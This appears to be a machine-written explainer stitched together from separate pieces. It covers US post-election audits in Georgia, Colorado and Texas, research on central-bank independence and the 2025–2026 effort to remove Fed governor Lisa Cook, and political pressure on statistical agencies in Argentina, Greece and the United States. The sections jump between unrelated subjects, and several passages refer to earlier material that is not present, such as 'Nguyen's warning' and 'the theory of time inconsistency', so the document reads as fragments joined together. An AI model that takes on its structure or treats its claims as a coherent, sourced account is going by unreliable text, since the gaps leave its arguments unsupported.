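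In 2022 and 2024, Georgia audited random batches of ballots in a single contest each time. Niesse (2022) reported that the hand count of nearly 165,000 ballots after the December 2022 Senate runoff gave the Democrat five more votes than the machine count and the Republican four fewer. In 2024, 381 of 442 batches in the presidential race matched exactly, according to Georgia CEO's *Georgia's 2024 Statewide Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Voting System Accuracy* (2024). Georgia audited two contests for the first time after its May 2026 primary, and 20 after the November general election. State law now lists the contests to be audited, as Verified Voting explains, so officials have much less freedom to pick easy ones.

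Focal News reports that workers examined 600 batches in November and that 99.98 percent of "vote opportunities" matched the reported results. A vote opportunity is one ballot checked for one contest. The hand and machine counts differed on about 300 of the 1,539,171 vote opportunities. The workers handled 1,050,204 ballots and checked an average of about one and a half contests on each, although a typical ballot included seven of the 20 contests.

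The state's figures for different years are easy to misread, because a very accurate count can produce both a figure like 99.98 percent and one that sounds much worse, like 2024's exact match in 86 percent of batches. For example, 300 differences scattered at random over 600 batches would put at least one in about 40 percent of them.

A high match rate does not by itself confirm a winner because, unlike the risk limit, it does not take the margin into account. If a candidate won by 0.01 percent, a 99.98 percent match could leave the outcome in doubt. If she won by 12 points, even a 97 percent match would be enough, because switching 3 percent of the votes moves the margin by only 6 points.

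Raffensperger certified the results on November 21, making a Democratic sweep of the statewide offices official (Tagami, 2026, *It's official*). A Republican is more believable when he confirms his own party's defeat than when he confirms its victory, because the defeat goes against his party's interest. Cyber Ninjas' count was more believable than its funding suggested for the same reason.

Colorado's audit found no discrepancies caused by the voting system. Nearly 95 percent of the state's voters used mail ballots (Brown 2026, *Colorado certifies November election results; nearly 2.74 million ballots cast*). Most voters filled in their own ballots at home, so a hacked touchscreen could not have changed their choices. Ten days before the audit ended, the campaign of Lauren Boebert, a Republican member of Congress who was behind in the count, complained of "unusual voting patterns". The secretary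 of state replied that the elections were "safe, secure and accurate" (Hutzler 2026, *Colorado defends its elections after Boebert campaign alleges voting irregularities*). The audit was better evidence about the scanners than this reply, but it may not have put a risk limit on her race. In 2025, at least, the state targeted statewide and countywide contests, and a congressional district is usually neither.

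### What the name promises

According to Texas's official announcement, reprinted in The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas Secretary of State Initiates Two Audits of the Nov. 3 Election* (2026), 16 other states conduct "similar audits". MIT Election Lab counts only seven that require risk-limiting audits (RLAs). Part of the gap probably comes from states such as Ohio, Oregon and Washington, which require a traditional audit but let officials run an RLA instead. A voter whose state "does audits" may therefore have no guarantee of an RLA.

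Even a real risk-limiting audit (RLA) covers only the contests that officials audit. In May 2022, the machine count in DeKalb County, Georgia, put Michelle Long Spears third in a primary for the county commission. She noticed that she had no votes in several precincts, including the one where she and her husband had voted. Workers had made mistakes reprogramming the machines after another candidate withdrew. A hand count moved her into first place, and she won the runoff. Georgia's statewide audits did not cover county commission races, so finding the error depended on a candidate reading the results closely.

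Some audits cannot change the outcome. Besides its new risk-limiting audit, Texas requires counties to hand-count a small sample after each election. In January 2026, the Democrat Taylor Rehmet won a state senate seat in Tarrant County, in a district that Trump had carried by more than 17 points. The county's elections administrator asked to hand-count every ballot because there were few of them and only one race, calling it a "unique opportunity" to demonstrate that the equipment was reliable, in a letter quoted by KERA News (2026). But the hand-count audit cannot change a result in Texas, though a recount can, as Tarrant County (2026) explains. A candidate who lost through a machine error would still have to request a recount.

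An audit whose results have no legal effect is seriously defective because it cannot correct a wrong winner, as a risk-limiting audit (RLA) must. According to Radcliffe, a full hand recount may follow in the new Texas RLA if the sample is not convincing, but the theory requires one.

The paper ballots themselves can also be wrong. Verified Voting notes that most Texas counties have every voter use a ballot-marking device, the kind of touchscreen that Appel and Stark warn about, so the Senate audit would confirm whatever the devices printed. Critics of Georgia's voting machines raised the same objection in 2022. Niesse reported that state officials replied that paper ballots can be used to check the machines, and that there was no evidence of tampering in any election. The first part of that reply doesn't address the critics' concern that the paper itself might be wrong.

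### Officials who audit themselves

In November 2026, Griswold's office confirmed the accuracy of an election in which she ran for attorney general and won. Nothing suggests that she did anything wrong, but hers is an extreme case of a common arrangement, in which election officials check their own work. Griffiths, a former auditor, objects to this arrangement in *Auditing the Audits* (2026), written on behalf of the Election Truth Alliance, an advocacy group that questions the 2024 results. He compares elections with publicly traded companies, which need outside auditors who are licensed, rotate between clients and face inspection themselves. The United States has more than 8,000 election jurisdictions and no national body that audits them. In most, Griffiths writes, the officials who run an election also certify it, and they rarely widen the search when they find a discrepancy.

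In Colorado, county party chairs nominate the people who read the ballots, so each audit board has a Democrat and a Republican (Gigafact, *Are Colorado election audits run solely by Democrats?*, 2026). Boulder County's *Official Results for the 2025 Coordinated Election Posted following successful Risk-Limiting Audit* (2025) lists six Democrats and six Republicans. If the discrepancies could affect the margin, the state must examine more ballots, so expanding the audit is not left to an official's discretion.

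An official cannot steer Colorado's audit toward clean ballots, because anyone can repeat the random draw of ballots using the seed and audit software code that the state publishes, as *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (Colorado Department of State, 2025) explains.

Georgia relies on similar safeguards. In May 2026 the secretary of state's office opened its dice roll to the public (Homan, 2026, *Georgia officials kicked off an audit of this month's election*), and counties count the chosen batches in public. The state publishes the machine tallies for every batch, and when an audit begins it posts a hash of them, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single number. *Raffensperger Announces Primary Runoff Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count* (Georgia Secretary of State, 2026) describes how to check the tallies against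 the hash. The hash makes it very hard for an official to correct a false tally after learning that auditors will look at it. VotingWorks, a nonprofit, runs the audit for the state, but it checks the work of the office that hires it.

Griffiths's comparison with companies may make financial auditors look worse than he intends. He admits that Enron, Wirecard and Parmalat collapsed despite having outside auditors. Companies generally choose and pay those auditors, and competitors can't read the books. In an election, the losing party has a strong reason to look for mistakes and can send its own observers. But Arizona's senators hired an outsider who was less independent than the county officials he was checking.

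The complaint is strongest on custody. Party observers watch the dice rolls and read the ballots, but by then the ballots have usually spent days in a storeroom, and election officials hold the keys. When Texas announced its audit, the activist Joe Oltmann, who has promoted disputed claims about the 2020 election, demanded that the state publish "every chain of custody record". He also wanted a hand count of the whole race, which is unnecessary with a 12-point margin. His demand for the records is reasonable, because a hand count cannot show that the ballots are the ones voters cast.

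## Historical data on central-bank independence

The theory of time inconsistency predicts lower inflation where politicians have less control over the central bank. To test this, researchers first have to measure independence.

### Scoring the law

In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992), Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti scored the central-bank laws of 72 countries from 1950 to 1989 on 16 points, each from 0 for no independence to 1 for full independence. For example, a law scores 1 on term length if the governor serves more than eight years, and 0 on dismissal if the government can fire the governor at will. Limits on lending to the government make up half of the final index, because a government that can borrow freely from its central bank can pay its bills with new money. Rules about the governor make up 20 percent, and the bank's objectives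 and its control over policy make up 15 percent each.

Alesina and Summers used a simpler scale from 1 to 4 in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993). They compared 16 rich countries, including these eight:

| Country | Independence score | Average inflation, 1955–1988 (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 4 | 3.0 |
| Switzerland | 4 | 3.2 |
| United States | 3.5 | 4.1 |
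| Japan | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 6.7 |
| Italy | 1.75 | 7.3 |
| Spain | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| New Zealand | 1 | 7.6 |

Countries with more independent central banks had lower and steadier inflation, and their growth and unemployment were no worse. Alesina and Summers found no sign of a less stable economy, although Rogoff's model had predicted less stable employment under a tough central banker.

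Sixteen countries are a small sample. The scores also rest on researchers' judgment, as Drechsel (2026) notes in *Political Pressure on the Fed*. A researcher who already knows that Germany had low inflation may be tempted to rate its central bank as more independent than it was.

### Laws that governments ignore

Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti found that their index of legal independence predicted inflation in rich countries but not in developing ones, where the turnover of central-bank governors predicted it better. Argentine law gave the governor a four-year term, but governors lasted only about a year on average, because by custom they offered to resign when the government changed. Someone who read only the law would have thought the central bank much more independent than it was.

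Governor turnover is also an imperfect measure of central-bank independence. A government may fire a governor because inflation is already high, and a governor who always obeys may keep the job for decades.

*When Does Policy Reform Work?* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) examines inflation after countries gave their central banks more legal independence. Inflation fell most where politicians faced moderate constraints on their power. The reforms did little where politicians faced few constraints, presumably because a government that ignores other laws can ignore this one. They also did little where constraints were already strong and there was less to fix.

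### Does independence cause low inflation?

Low inflation and an independent central bank may both come from a public that hates inflation. In *Declarations Are Not Enough* (1995), Adam Posen made a similar argument about the financial industry, saying that independence survives only if a powerful group defends it and that this group is usually the financial industry. He estimated the industry's opposition to inflation, and its power to act on it, from features such as whether banks may also deal in securities and whether the country has a federal government. His estimate predicted both independence and low inflation, and once he took it into account, independence explained almost nothing about inflation. But the measure is indirect, since it doesn't record what bankers lobbied for.

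Campillo and Miron (1996), in *Why Does Inflation Differ Across Countries?*, compared countries' inflation from 1973 to 1994. They found that legal independence mattered little once they controlled for other possible causes, including openness to trade, public debt and past inflation. But controlling for past inflation may be too strict. If an independent central bank had kept inflation low in the 1960s, this control would attribute the bank's effect to the country's history.

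Later researchers have tried to address these objections with more data. Klomp and de Haan (2010) pooled 59 studies in *Inflation and Central Bank Independence*. They found that journals had favored studies with striking results, but a real link between independence and low inflation remained after they corrected for this. Baumann, Schomaker and Rossi (2021) used newer statistical methods meant to separate cause from correlation, and found no strong support for the claim that long periods of independence lower inflation.

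Davide Romelli introduced an index in *The Political Economy of Reforms in Central Bank Design* (2022) that uses 42 questions to score the laws of 154 countries from 1972 to 2017. Researchers can therefore compare a country before and after a reform, which is fairer than comparing two different countries, such as Germany and Spain. Romelli found that countries were more likely to reform when they had a loan program with the International Monetary Fund or when their neighbors' central banks were more independent. These reforms partly answer Posen's argument, because outside pressure helped bring them about. But the index still measures laws, so it has the same weakness in countries like Argentina.

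The correlation is therefore real, at least among rich countries, but comparisons between countries can't establish how much of it is due to independence. Sudden changes in a single country are better evidence.

### Britain in 1997

On May 6, 1997, days after winning an election, Britain's Labour government announced that the Bank of England would set interest rates itself. The government kept the right to choose the inflation target, so the Bank gained only instrument independence. Few investors had expected the announcement, so any sudden change in their forecasts was probably a response to it.

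Britain sells ordinary government bonds and bonds whose payments rise with prices. The difference between their yields shows roughly how much inflation investors expect, plus some compensation for risk. After the announcement, expected inflation over the following decade fell by about half a percentage point. The effect seems to have lasted. Gürkaynak, Levin and Swanson (2010), in *Does Inflation Targeting Anchor Long-Run Inflation Expectations?*, found that before 1997 surprising economic news moved investors' forecasts of inflation in the distant future, but afterwards it hardly did.

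The government raised interest rates by a quarter of a point on the same day, which may explain a little of the immediate drop. These results also show what investors believed, and investors can be wrong. But they had money at stake, so their trades are probably better evidence than answers to a poll.

### Turkey from 2019

Turkey, by contrast, reduced its central bank's independence. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who believes that high interest rates cause inflation, dismissed three central-bank governors in less than two years: Murat Çetinkaya in July 2019, Murat Uysal in November 2020, and Naci Ağbal in March 2021. Ağbal had raised the main interest rate to 19 percent two days before his dismissal. The lira fell by as much as 15 percent when markets reopened.

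Ağbal's successor cut the rate to 14 percent by the end of 2021, although inflation was rising. Official inflation passed 85 percent in October 2022. World energy and food prices can explain only a small part of that, because they also rose for the euro area that year, and inflation there peaked below 11 percent. Throughout, the law named price stability as the central bank's main goal.

Turkey is only one country, and Erdoğan's views on interest rates are unusual. Even so, the order of events is more convincing than a correlation, because a governor raised rates and lost his job for it, and his successor cut them.

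### Measuring political pressure

Presidents can also put pressure on a central bank without firing anyone. The economist Thomas Drechsel searched the daily schedules of US presidents from 1933 to 2016 for meetings and calls with Federal Reserve officials. He found more than 800, lasting 53 minutes on average. Richard Nixon had 160 and Bill Clinton had six.

A president may call the Fed's chair for advice during a recession, so the number of conversations doesn't measure how often presidents make threats. Drechsel therefore built his analysis around a case with a fairly clear motive. Nixon wanted cheap credit before the 1972 election and met the Fed's chair, Arthur Burns, 34 times in the second half of 1971. Burns, a friend of Nixon's, reportedly gave in.

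Drechsel used a vector autoregression, a set of equations in which each economic series depends on the past values of all of them. He looked for unexplained movements in which conversations increased, interest rates fell and prices began to rise, and he required that such a movement be the main cause of the surge in conversations in late 1971. Ten extra conversations in a quarter go with interest rates one percentage point lower and, after several years, prices 4 percent higher. Drechsel's headline figure is that six months of pressure half as intense as Nixon's raises prices by about 7 percent over a decade. This comes from scaling up the 4 percent in proportion to 17 conversations, half of Nixon's 34.

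The president gains little from this pressure. Drechsel found no clear gain in output and no change in unemployment, as Barro and Gordon's model predicts when the public expects the inflation. Pressure also raised people's inflation forecasts much more than an ordinary interest-rate cut did, but only after a long delay.

Drechsel's definition of pressure requires prices to rise at first, so his method assumes part of the answer, but the size and persistence of the rise are findings. Two simpler methods also showed prices rising strongly after conversations increased. Much else happened in 1971, including the end of the postwar system of fixed exchange rates, but when Drechsel looked for a general inflationary shock in that year and ignored the conversations, the effect on prices soon faded. Adding Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the Fed in the 1960s gave similar results. Drechsel's estimates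 of the amount of pressure are very uncertain outside the 1960s and 1970s.

Baretti, Collodel and Zacché (2026), in *Jawboning the Fed*, measured public political pressure on the Fed. They used three AI language models to sort Reuters articles from 1988 to 2025 and kept a case only when at least two models agreed. This left 923 occasions when a US politician commented on the Fed. Each public demand for easier policy lowered investors' forecasts of interest rates over the next three months by about a hundredth of a percentage point. If the Fed usually moves in quarter-point steps, investors thought a cut was about four percentage points more likely.

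Investors would have ignored these demands for rate cuts if they had thought the Fed was completely independent. The effect was larger when the Fed's board was politically aligned with the administration, which is hard to explain if politicians were only asking for cuts when the economy needed them. It was also larger outside Donald Trump's presidencies than during them.

Baretti and colleagues found no change in investors' inflation expectations, which they take as a sign of confidence in the Fed. That may be too optimistic, since the effect Drechsel found on forecasts appears only after a long delay, and a study of daily prices would probably miss it. Evidence from other countries also suggests that pressure matters, as Carola Binder's data on 118 central banks, which Baretti and colleagues summarize, link political demands for easier policy to higher inflation later.

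### When the Fed began to publish its transcripts

An accident at the Fed let economists test Nguyen's warning that experts behave differently when the public is watching. Staff had long taped the meetings of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, to write the minutes. Most members thought the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993 the chair, Alan Greenspan, told Congress that typed transcripts existed, and the committee soon agreed to publish them with a five-year delay. The older transcripts therefore record what members said when they didn't expect the public to read it.

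Hansen, McMahon and Prat's *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018) used software to identify the topics of each statement in these records, and compared newer members with longer-serving ones before and after 1993. Newer members should respond more to publicity because they still have reputations to make.

They found both effects that theorists had predicted. Newer members became more disciplined. When the committee discussed the economy, they covered more topics and cited more figures, which suggests they prepared better. They also conformed more. In the debate over interest rates that followed, they spoke up less, kept to fewer topics and sounded more like Greenspan. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage had already found, in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), that members voiced fewer disagreements with Greenspan's proposals once they knew about the transcripts.

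To weigh the two effects, Hansen and colleagues measured how often other members later took up the topics that a member had raised. Newer members became more influential by this measure, so they concluded that the gain in discipline was larger. This is limited evidence against keeping deliberation secret, because a committee can take up a member's topics without making better decisions, and members who wanted to argue freely could do so before the meeting.

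### The attempt to remove Lisa Cook

Trump has repeatedly demanded lower interest rates, partly so the government can borrow more cheaply. On August 20, 2025, the head of the federal housing agency, William Pulte, accused Lisa Cook, one of the Fed's seven governors, of mortgage fraud. He said that in 2021, before she joined the Fed, she had claimed two homes at once as her main residence. Within half an hour, Trump wrote that "Cook must resign, now!!!" On August 25, he told Cook she was fired. He also dismissed the head of the labor-statistics bureau that month.

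Before Donald Trump tried to fire Cook, no president had tried to fire a Federal Reserve governor. Cook's term runs until 2038, and the law lets a president remove her only "for cause". She denies the accusation against her, and prosecutors have not charged her. She sued, and lower courts let her stay in office while the case continued. Sherman (2026), in *Supreme Court rules against Donald Trump in his quest to fire Fed*, notes that replacing her could give Trump a majority on the board. That alone would not give him control of interest rates, because representatives of the Fed's regional banks also vote on them.

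In January 2026 the Justice Department opened a criminal investigation of Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, over his brief testimony about a building renovation. A judge threw out the subpoenas (Rugaber, 2026, *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up*), and the department ended the investigation in late April. Kevin Warsh has since replaced Powell as chair, but Powell remains on the board as a governor.

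### Two rulings on the same day

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court decided two cases about the president's power to fire officials. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote both majority opinions. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, six justices held that Congress could not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal. The commission enforces antitrust and consumer law by making rules, investigating companies and imposing penalties. The majority considered these executive powers, which the Constitution gives to the president, and concluded that the president may fire the people who exercise them. The ruling overturned a 1935 precedent. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) explains that the president can now fire the heads of most independent regulators at will, including those responsible for nuclear power and product safety.

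Roberts, Brett Kavanaugh and the three liberal justices reached a different result for the Fed. In the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), they held that:

- courts may review a president's reasons for removing a governor
- "cause" sets a substantial threshold, which depends on how serious the misconduct was and how closely it relates to the governor's duties
- a governor must receive notice of the charges and a chance to answer them
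- courts may keep a governor in office while the case continues
- Congress may constitutionally protect governors in this way.

The majority based the exception largely on history. Alexander Hamilton had wanted private directors for the first national bank because even a "suspicion" of political manipulation would damage its credit. Roberts added that "the appearance of independence" is as important to the Fed's design as independence itself. If people doubt that a central bank is independent, they may expect inflation and demand higher wages, even if the bank is in fact independent.

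In dissent, Clarence Thomas considered the Fed's protection from removal unconstitutional for the same reasons as the trade commission's. Amy Coney Barrett, also dissenting, wrote that the case didn't raise the question of whether that protection was constitutional and that the majority's answer was in "serious tension" with *Slaughter*, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026).

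The court did not decide whether Cook had committed fraud or whether the accusation, if true, would be good enough cause. A footnote says that Trump may try again if he follows the proper procedure.

### How markets reacted

Markets reacted modestly to both the investigation of Powell and the ruling on Cook. On January 12, just after news of the investigation, gold futures rose 2.5 percent to a record, according to Wealth Professional's *Markets cheer record gold and equities despite Powell criminal probe*. The dollar fell by about a third of a percent and long-term interest rates edged up. Investors who feared political control of the Fed would move prices in these directions, but the changes in the dollar and interest rates were small, and stocks rose. According to Econbrowser's *Bond Yields and Dollar and Odds on Powell* (2026), the chance on the betting site Kalshi that Powell would lose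 his job early rose from 8 percent to 16.5 percent, then fell back to about 8 by the next day, after a few Republican senators objected.

On the day of the rulings, the interest rate on ten-year government bonds rose by a hundredth of a percentage point, to 4.37 percent, according to Derivative Path's *Supreme Court Blocks Removal of Fed Governor Cook*. Stocks rose by more than 1 percent, but mainly because of technology companies. Investors may still care about independence. As Singh (2026) points out in *Why Does the Fed Need Special Exclusions Anyway?*, they had widely expected the court to side with Cook, and prices respond only to surprises. A ruling against her might have moved prices much more.

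### The second attempt

Trump said he had lost on a procedural issue and would act immediately, according to Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception*. By early August the White House had demanded that Cook respond to the accusation. In October it set up a "committee of inquiry" to recommend whether there is cause to fire her. Its three members are Trump's chief economic adviser, his choice for labor secretary and an official he chose to lead another agency.

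The committee did not hold its hearing on the first scheduled date, in early November. On November 6 both sides asked the judge to pause the lawsuit, as Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook after Supreme Court blocks* (2026) reported. On November 17 Cook's lawyer announced that she would not attend the hearing, now set for December 14, and called the committee a façade for a decision Trump had already made. The committee has said it may hold her absence against her, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). Cook was still a governor in early December.

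A recommendation to fire Cook would be weak evidence that she did anything wrong, because three people who owe their positions to her accuser might well recommend it even if she were innocent. The courts can still review a dismissal, and their review is more credible because Trump cannot fire the judges.

The law has kept Cook in office for more than a year, but the majority in her case worried about a less visible harm. A governor who knows that any old misstep could become a pretext for dismissal may think about that when she votes. The Fed did not cut its main interest rate in the first half of 2026, despite Trump's demands. But inflation was high and some Fed officials were already suggesting an increase, so an outsider can't tell whether the Fed would have raised rates sooner without the pressure.

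## Case histories of statistical agencies under political pressure

Central banks set interest rates using official figures for prices and jobs, and voters judge governments by the same figures, so politicians have reasons to interfere with them. A low reported inflation rate makes a government look competent, and it saves money if the government has promised pensions or bond payments that rise with prices.

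### Safeguards and the abuses they block

In 2014 the UN General Assembly endorsed ten Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics. They include choosing methods on professional grounds alone, explaining those methods to the public, and keeping individual answers confidential. Nobody can enforce the principles, so in practice agencies' protection comes from national rules.

A minister who could choose when to publish statistics might hold back bad news until after an election. As Johnson (2026) explains in *Threats to Headline Economic Statistics*, the United States therefore sets release dates in advance for 36 major statistics, including inflation, output and unemployment, so an unexplained delay becomes a warning sign.

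Officials could also change the formula, for example by dropping a product whose price was soaring. If the agency has published its methods, outside economists can notice the change. But publishing the formula doesn't protect against false price data.

Dividing the work among many people makes official statistics harder to fake. US output figures draw on more than 300 sources, and only about a third of them are federal. Anyone who wanted to fake the total would have to recruit accomplices in many places, or change it at the end and explain why it no longer matched its parts.

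Ministers who see a figure early can prepare excuses or press the agency to reconsider it. Britain let them see many figures 24 hours before publication until 2017, when the national statistician ended the practice at the Office for National Statistics (ONS). US presidents receive the monthly jobs figures the day before publication. On June 1, 2018, about an hour before the report came out, Donald Trump wrote on Twitter that he was looking forward to it, and investors correctly guessed that the news was good.

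A government that can fire the head of a statistical agency may not need to alter the figures itself. Britain's Statistics and Registration Service Act of 2007 put the Office for National Statistics under a board that answers to Parliament instead of to ministers. US law gives much weaker protection. The commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics serves four years "unless sooner removed", and the law sets no conditions for removal, according to Government Executive's *‘The neutrality of the agency has been eliminated’*. The White House budget office issues the rules on release dates and a newer "Trust Regulation" that obliges government departments to respect their statisticians' objectivity, so a president's own staff could rewrite both.

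### Argentina, 2007 to 2015

Argentina's statistics office, INDEC, kept secret the list of shops where it recorded prices. Cavallo (2021) recounts in *Real Time Inflation Measurement* that the government tried to identify those shops as inflation rose in the mid-2000s. With the list, officials could have pressed the shops to hold down a few prices, which would have kept the index low while prices rose elsewhere.

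INDEC's staff resisted, so in early 2007 the government replaced the head of price statistics and put its own people in charge. The staff had upheld the confidentiality rule, but nothing protected them from being replaced. INDEC then published false monthly inflation rates for almost nine years.

A university's surveys found that Argentine households, who saw prices rise as they shopped, thought inflation was much higher than the official rate. This was weak evidence, because people's impressions of prices are unreliable even when a statistics office is honest. The economist Alberto Cavallo found stronger evidence by writing software that collected prices from supermarket websites every day. His site, Inflación Verdadera ("true inflation"), combined the prices of two large Buenos Aires supermarkets using the methods that INDEC, the national statistics agency, had used before 2007, so the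 government couldn't easily blame the difference between his figures and the official ones on an unusual formula.

From 2007 to 2011, inflation averaged 8.5 percent a year in the official index and 20.1 percent in the online index. Over three and a half years, prices would rise by a third at the official rate and by 90 percent at the online rate.

An index built from supermarket websites might overstate inflation in any country, because it leaves out rents and most services. Cavallo (2013) tested this by using the same method in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, with data from the largest supermarket in each country. In all four, the online index came close to official inflation. Four countries are a small sample, and a method that went badly wrong in one country out of three would still match in all four about one time in five. But some provincial governments and local economists in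 Argentina also arrived at rates of around 20 percent, using prices they had collected separately.

In 2011 Argentina's government fined private consultants for publishing their own inflation estimates. Opposition members of Congress, whom it could not fine for what they said in office, then began announcing the average of the consultants' figures each month. In 2013 the International Monetary Fund censured Argentina, the first time it had censured any country for inaccurate data. A new government took office in December 2015, suspended the official price index and started a new one in 2016.

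Investors who held bonds linked to official inflation paid much of the cost. If official prices rose by 33 percent and real prices by 90 percent, each payment was worth about 30 percent less than the bond had promised. The government saved that money but then had to borrow from people who knew it had cheated. Households also had to work out for themselves how fast prices were rising. *Learning from Potentially-Biased Statistics* (Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia, 2016) used a survey experiment to study how they interpreted the false figures.

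### Greece after 2010

In Greece, prosecutors pursued a statistician for publishing accurate figures. Greek governments had understated their budget deficits for years. In October 2009 a newly elected government admitted that the year's deficit would be about 12.5 percent of national output, not the 3.7 percent its predecessor had forecast. Lenders lost confidence, and in May 2010 Greece accepted its first international bailout.

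In August 2010, under foreign pressure, Greece appointed Andreas Georgiou, formerly of the International Monetary Fund, to run its rebuilt statistics office. In November he reported a 2009 deficit of 15.4 percent of GDP. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, accepted the figure after years of doubting Greek data.

Prosecutors opened a criminal investigation in September 2011 and charged Georgiou in 2013. They accused him of inflating the deficit, and many Greeks believed he had done so to justify spending cuts. The American Statistical Association's *Greek Statistician Found Liable for Slander, Continues to Face Persecution* (2021) says he became "the scapegoat for the austerity measures". bankingnews.gr's *Δικαιώθηκε μετά από 15 χρόνια ο άνθρωπος που «έσπασε» το απόστημα* (2026) is sympathetic to him but describes his figures as the spark for the crisis. Greece had agreed to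 the bailout and the first cuts three months before he started work, so his figures could not have set off the crisis.

Courts cleared Georgiou of falsifying the deficit but convicted him of a much lesser offense, sending the figures to Eurostat without first letting his agency's board vote on them. According to the American Statistical Association's *Georgiou Requests Reopening of ‘Violation of Duty’ Case*, one court acquitted him of the lesser charge in 2016, but another retried him in 2017 and gave him a suspended two-year sentence. His lawyer compared the outcome to being charged over a fatal car crash and convicted of driving with an expired license, in comments to the Associated Press carried by Courthouse News.

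The European Statistics Code of Practice gives the head of an agency sole responsibility for its methods and the content of its releases. ISI (2025), the international association of statisticians, pointed out that Georgiou had followed that rule. A board vote would also have been a strange way to settle the size of a deficit, since the members could have voted for a number they knew was wrong.

A Greek court also convicted Georgiou of "simple slander", an offense that covered true statements if they damaged someone's reputation. In May 2023, Greece's supreme court annulled the decision upholding that conviction, according to the American Statistical Association (2023). Two months earlier, the European Court of Human Rights had ruled that his trial over the board vote was unfair. The supreme court agreed to reopen the board vote case in 2025 and annulled that conviction in September 2026,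 as Il Sole 24 Ore's *Grecia, l'uomo della verità sui conti assolto dopo 15 anni di persecuzioni* (2026) reported.

Outside inspection worked, but the protection for the agency's head, Georgiou, did not. It took him 15 years to clear his name, even though the code was unambiguous. Statisticians elsewhere could see what had happened to him, and some may have decided not to publish an unwelcome number.

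Eurostat's approval would be stronger evidence if Eurostat had no stake in the result, but it belongs to the European Commission, which was one of Greece's lenders and wanted spending cuts. Still, Eurostat had also rejected Greek figures that were too low long before there was a bailout to justify, so both its doubts and its approval are consistent with trying to get the number right.

### The United States, 2025

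On August 1, 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported weak job growth for July and cut its estimates for May and June by a total of 258,000 jobs. Within hours, President Trump fired its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer. He wrote that the numbers were "RIGGED" to make him look bad, and that she had also faked job numbers before the 2024 election to help his opponent, Kamala Harris. Eighty-six senators from both parties, including JD Vance, had voted to confirm McEntarfer, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer*.

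The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) routinely revises its job estimates. The first estimate uses the responses employers have sent so far, and the agency updates it as late responses arrive. Trump complained that the BLS had overstated job growth by 818,000 in the year to March 2024. But the BLS announced that correction itself in August 2024, less than three months before the election, whereas someone faking figures to help Harris would have waited until after the vote.

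Other data also pointed to a weak job market. On July 2, 2025, the payroll company ADP estimated that private employers cut 33,000 jobs in June. The BLS first estimated a gain of 147,000 for June, then lowered that to 14,000 on August 1. The revision brought its estimate closer to that of ADP, which Trump had not accused of wrongdoing, but one month proves little because ADP's monthly estimates often differ from the official ones.

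Trump first nominated E. J. Antoni, a conservative critic of the BLS, but withdrew the nomination after some Republicans objected. On August 7, 2026, the Senate voted 51 to 47 to confirm Brett Matsumoto, an economist who had joined the bureau in 2015. *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* (Mutikani, 2026) reported that there was no evidence of manipulated data. Since the firing, the BLS had published job losses in several months and a jump in inflation. A few hours before the vote on Matsumoto, it had also announced its largest downward revisions since the ones that led Trump to fire McEntarfer. An agency afraid to embarrass the president would probably not have released these figures.

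This is better evidence against large distortions than against small ones. An employee at another statistical agency told Government Executive that the firing stayed in people's minds as they made "hundreds of small judgment calls". Dividing work among many people protects better against one dishonest official than against a fear they all share. If a hundred choices each lowered the inflation rate by a thousandth of a percentage point, the rate would be 0.1 points too low. An error of that size could cost Social Security recipients about $1 billion.

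Matsumoto has promised that career staff will approve any change in methods and that the Bureau of Labor Statistics will announce changes in advance, with supporting research. But the administration is reclassifying about 50,000 government employees so it can fire them more easily. Erica Groshen, who led the bureau from 2013 to 2017, fears that the policy will extend to statisticians. Congress could give the commissioner stronger protection against removal, but the Supreme Court's 2026 rulings make it doubtful that such a law would survive.

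A government can also weaken a statistic by underfunding the agency that produces it. After inflation, the BLS's budget was 14 percent smaller in 2025 than in 2009, according to the American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025), so administrations of both parties share the blame. About a third of the bureau's 36 leadership posts were vacant in late 2025. The bureau stopped collecting some of the prices in its inflation index and dropped about 350 producer-price series. The administration also disbanded the committees of outside experts who advised the bureau. During a 43-day government shutdown that autumn, the BLS could not conduct its household survey, and for the first time it did not publish a monthly unemployment rate.

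### What the firing cost

Bloom, Groshen and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Reliable Statistics*, tried to put a price on the trust that McEntarfer's dismissal destroyed. They used an event study, which compares a measure just before and just after a sudden event. Their measure was an index that counts US newspaper articles about uncertainty over economic policy. They worked as follows:

1. The index averaged 251 in the week before August 1 and 378 in the week that began that day, a rise of about 127 points, or 50 percent.
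2. The revisions published that morning could have caused some of the rise. Using 482 jobs reports since 1985, they estimated how much the index usually moves after revisions of that size, and reduced the rise to 118 points.
3. Much else happened that week, including the resignation of a Federal Reserve governor, Adriana Kugler. Of 253 news articles that mentioned "uncertainty", 47 also mentioned McEntarfer or the BLS, so they attributed 18.6 percent of the rise to the firing. This left 22 points.
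4. A 2016 study had linked a 90-point rise lasting a month to a 1.1 percent fall in industrial production. Scaling this down to 22 points and one week gives 0.06 percent. They applied that to the whole economy and got a loss of $19.3 billion.
5. The BLS's annual budget was $704 million. Dividing the loss by the budget gives about $27, which they report as roughly $25 of benefit for every dollar spent.

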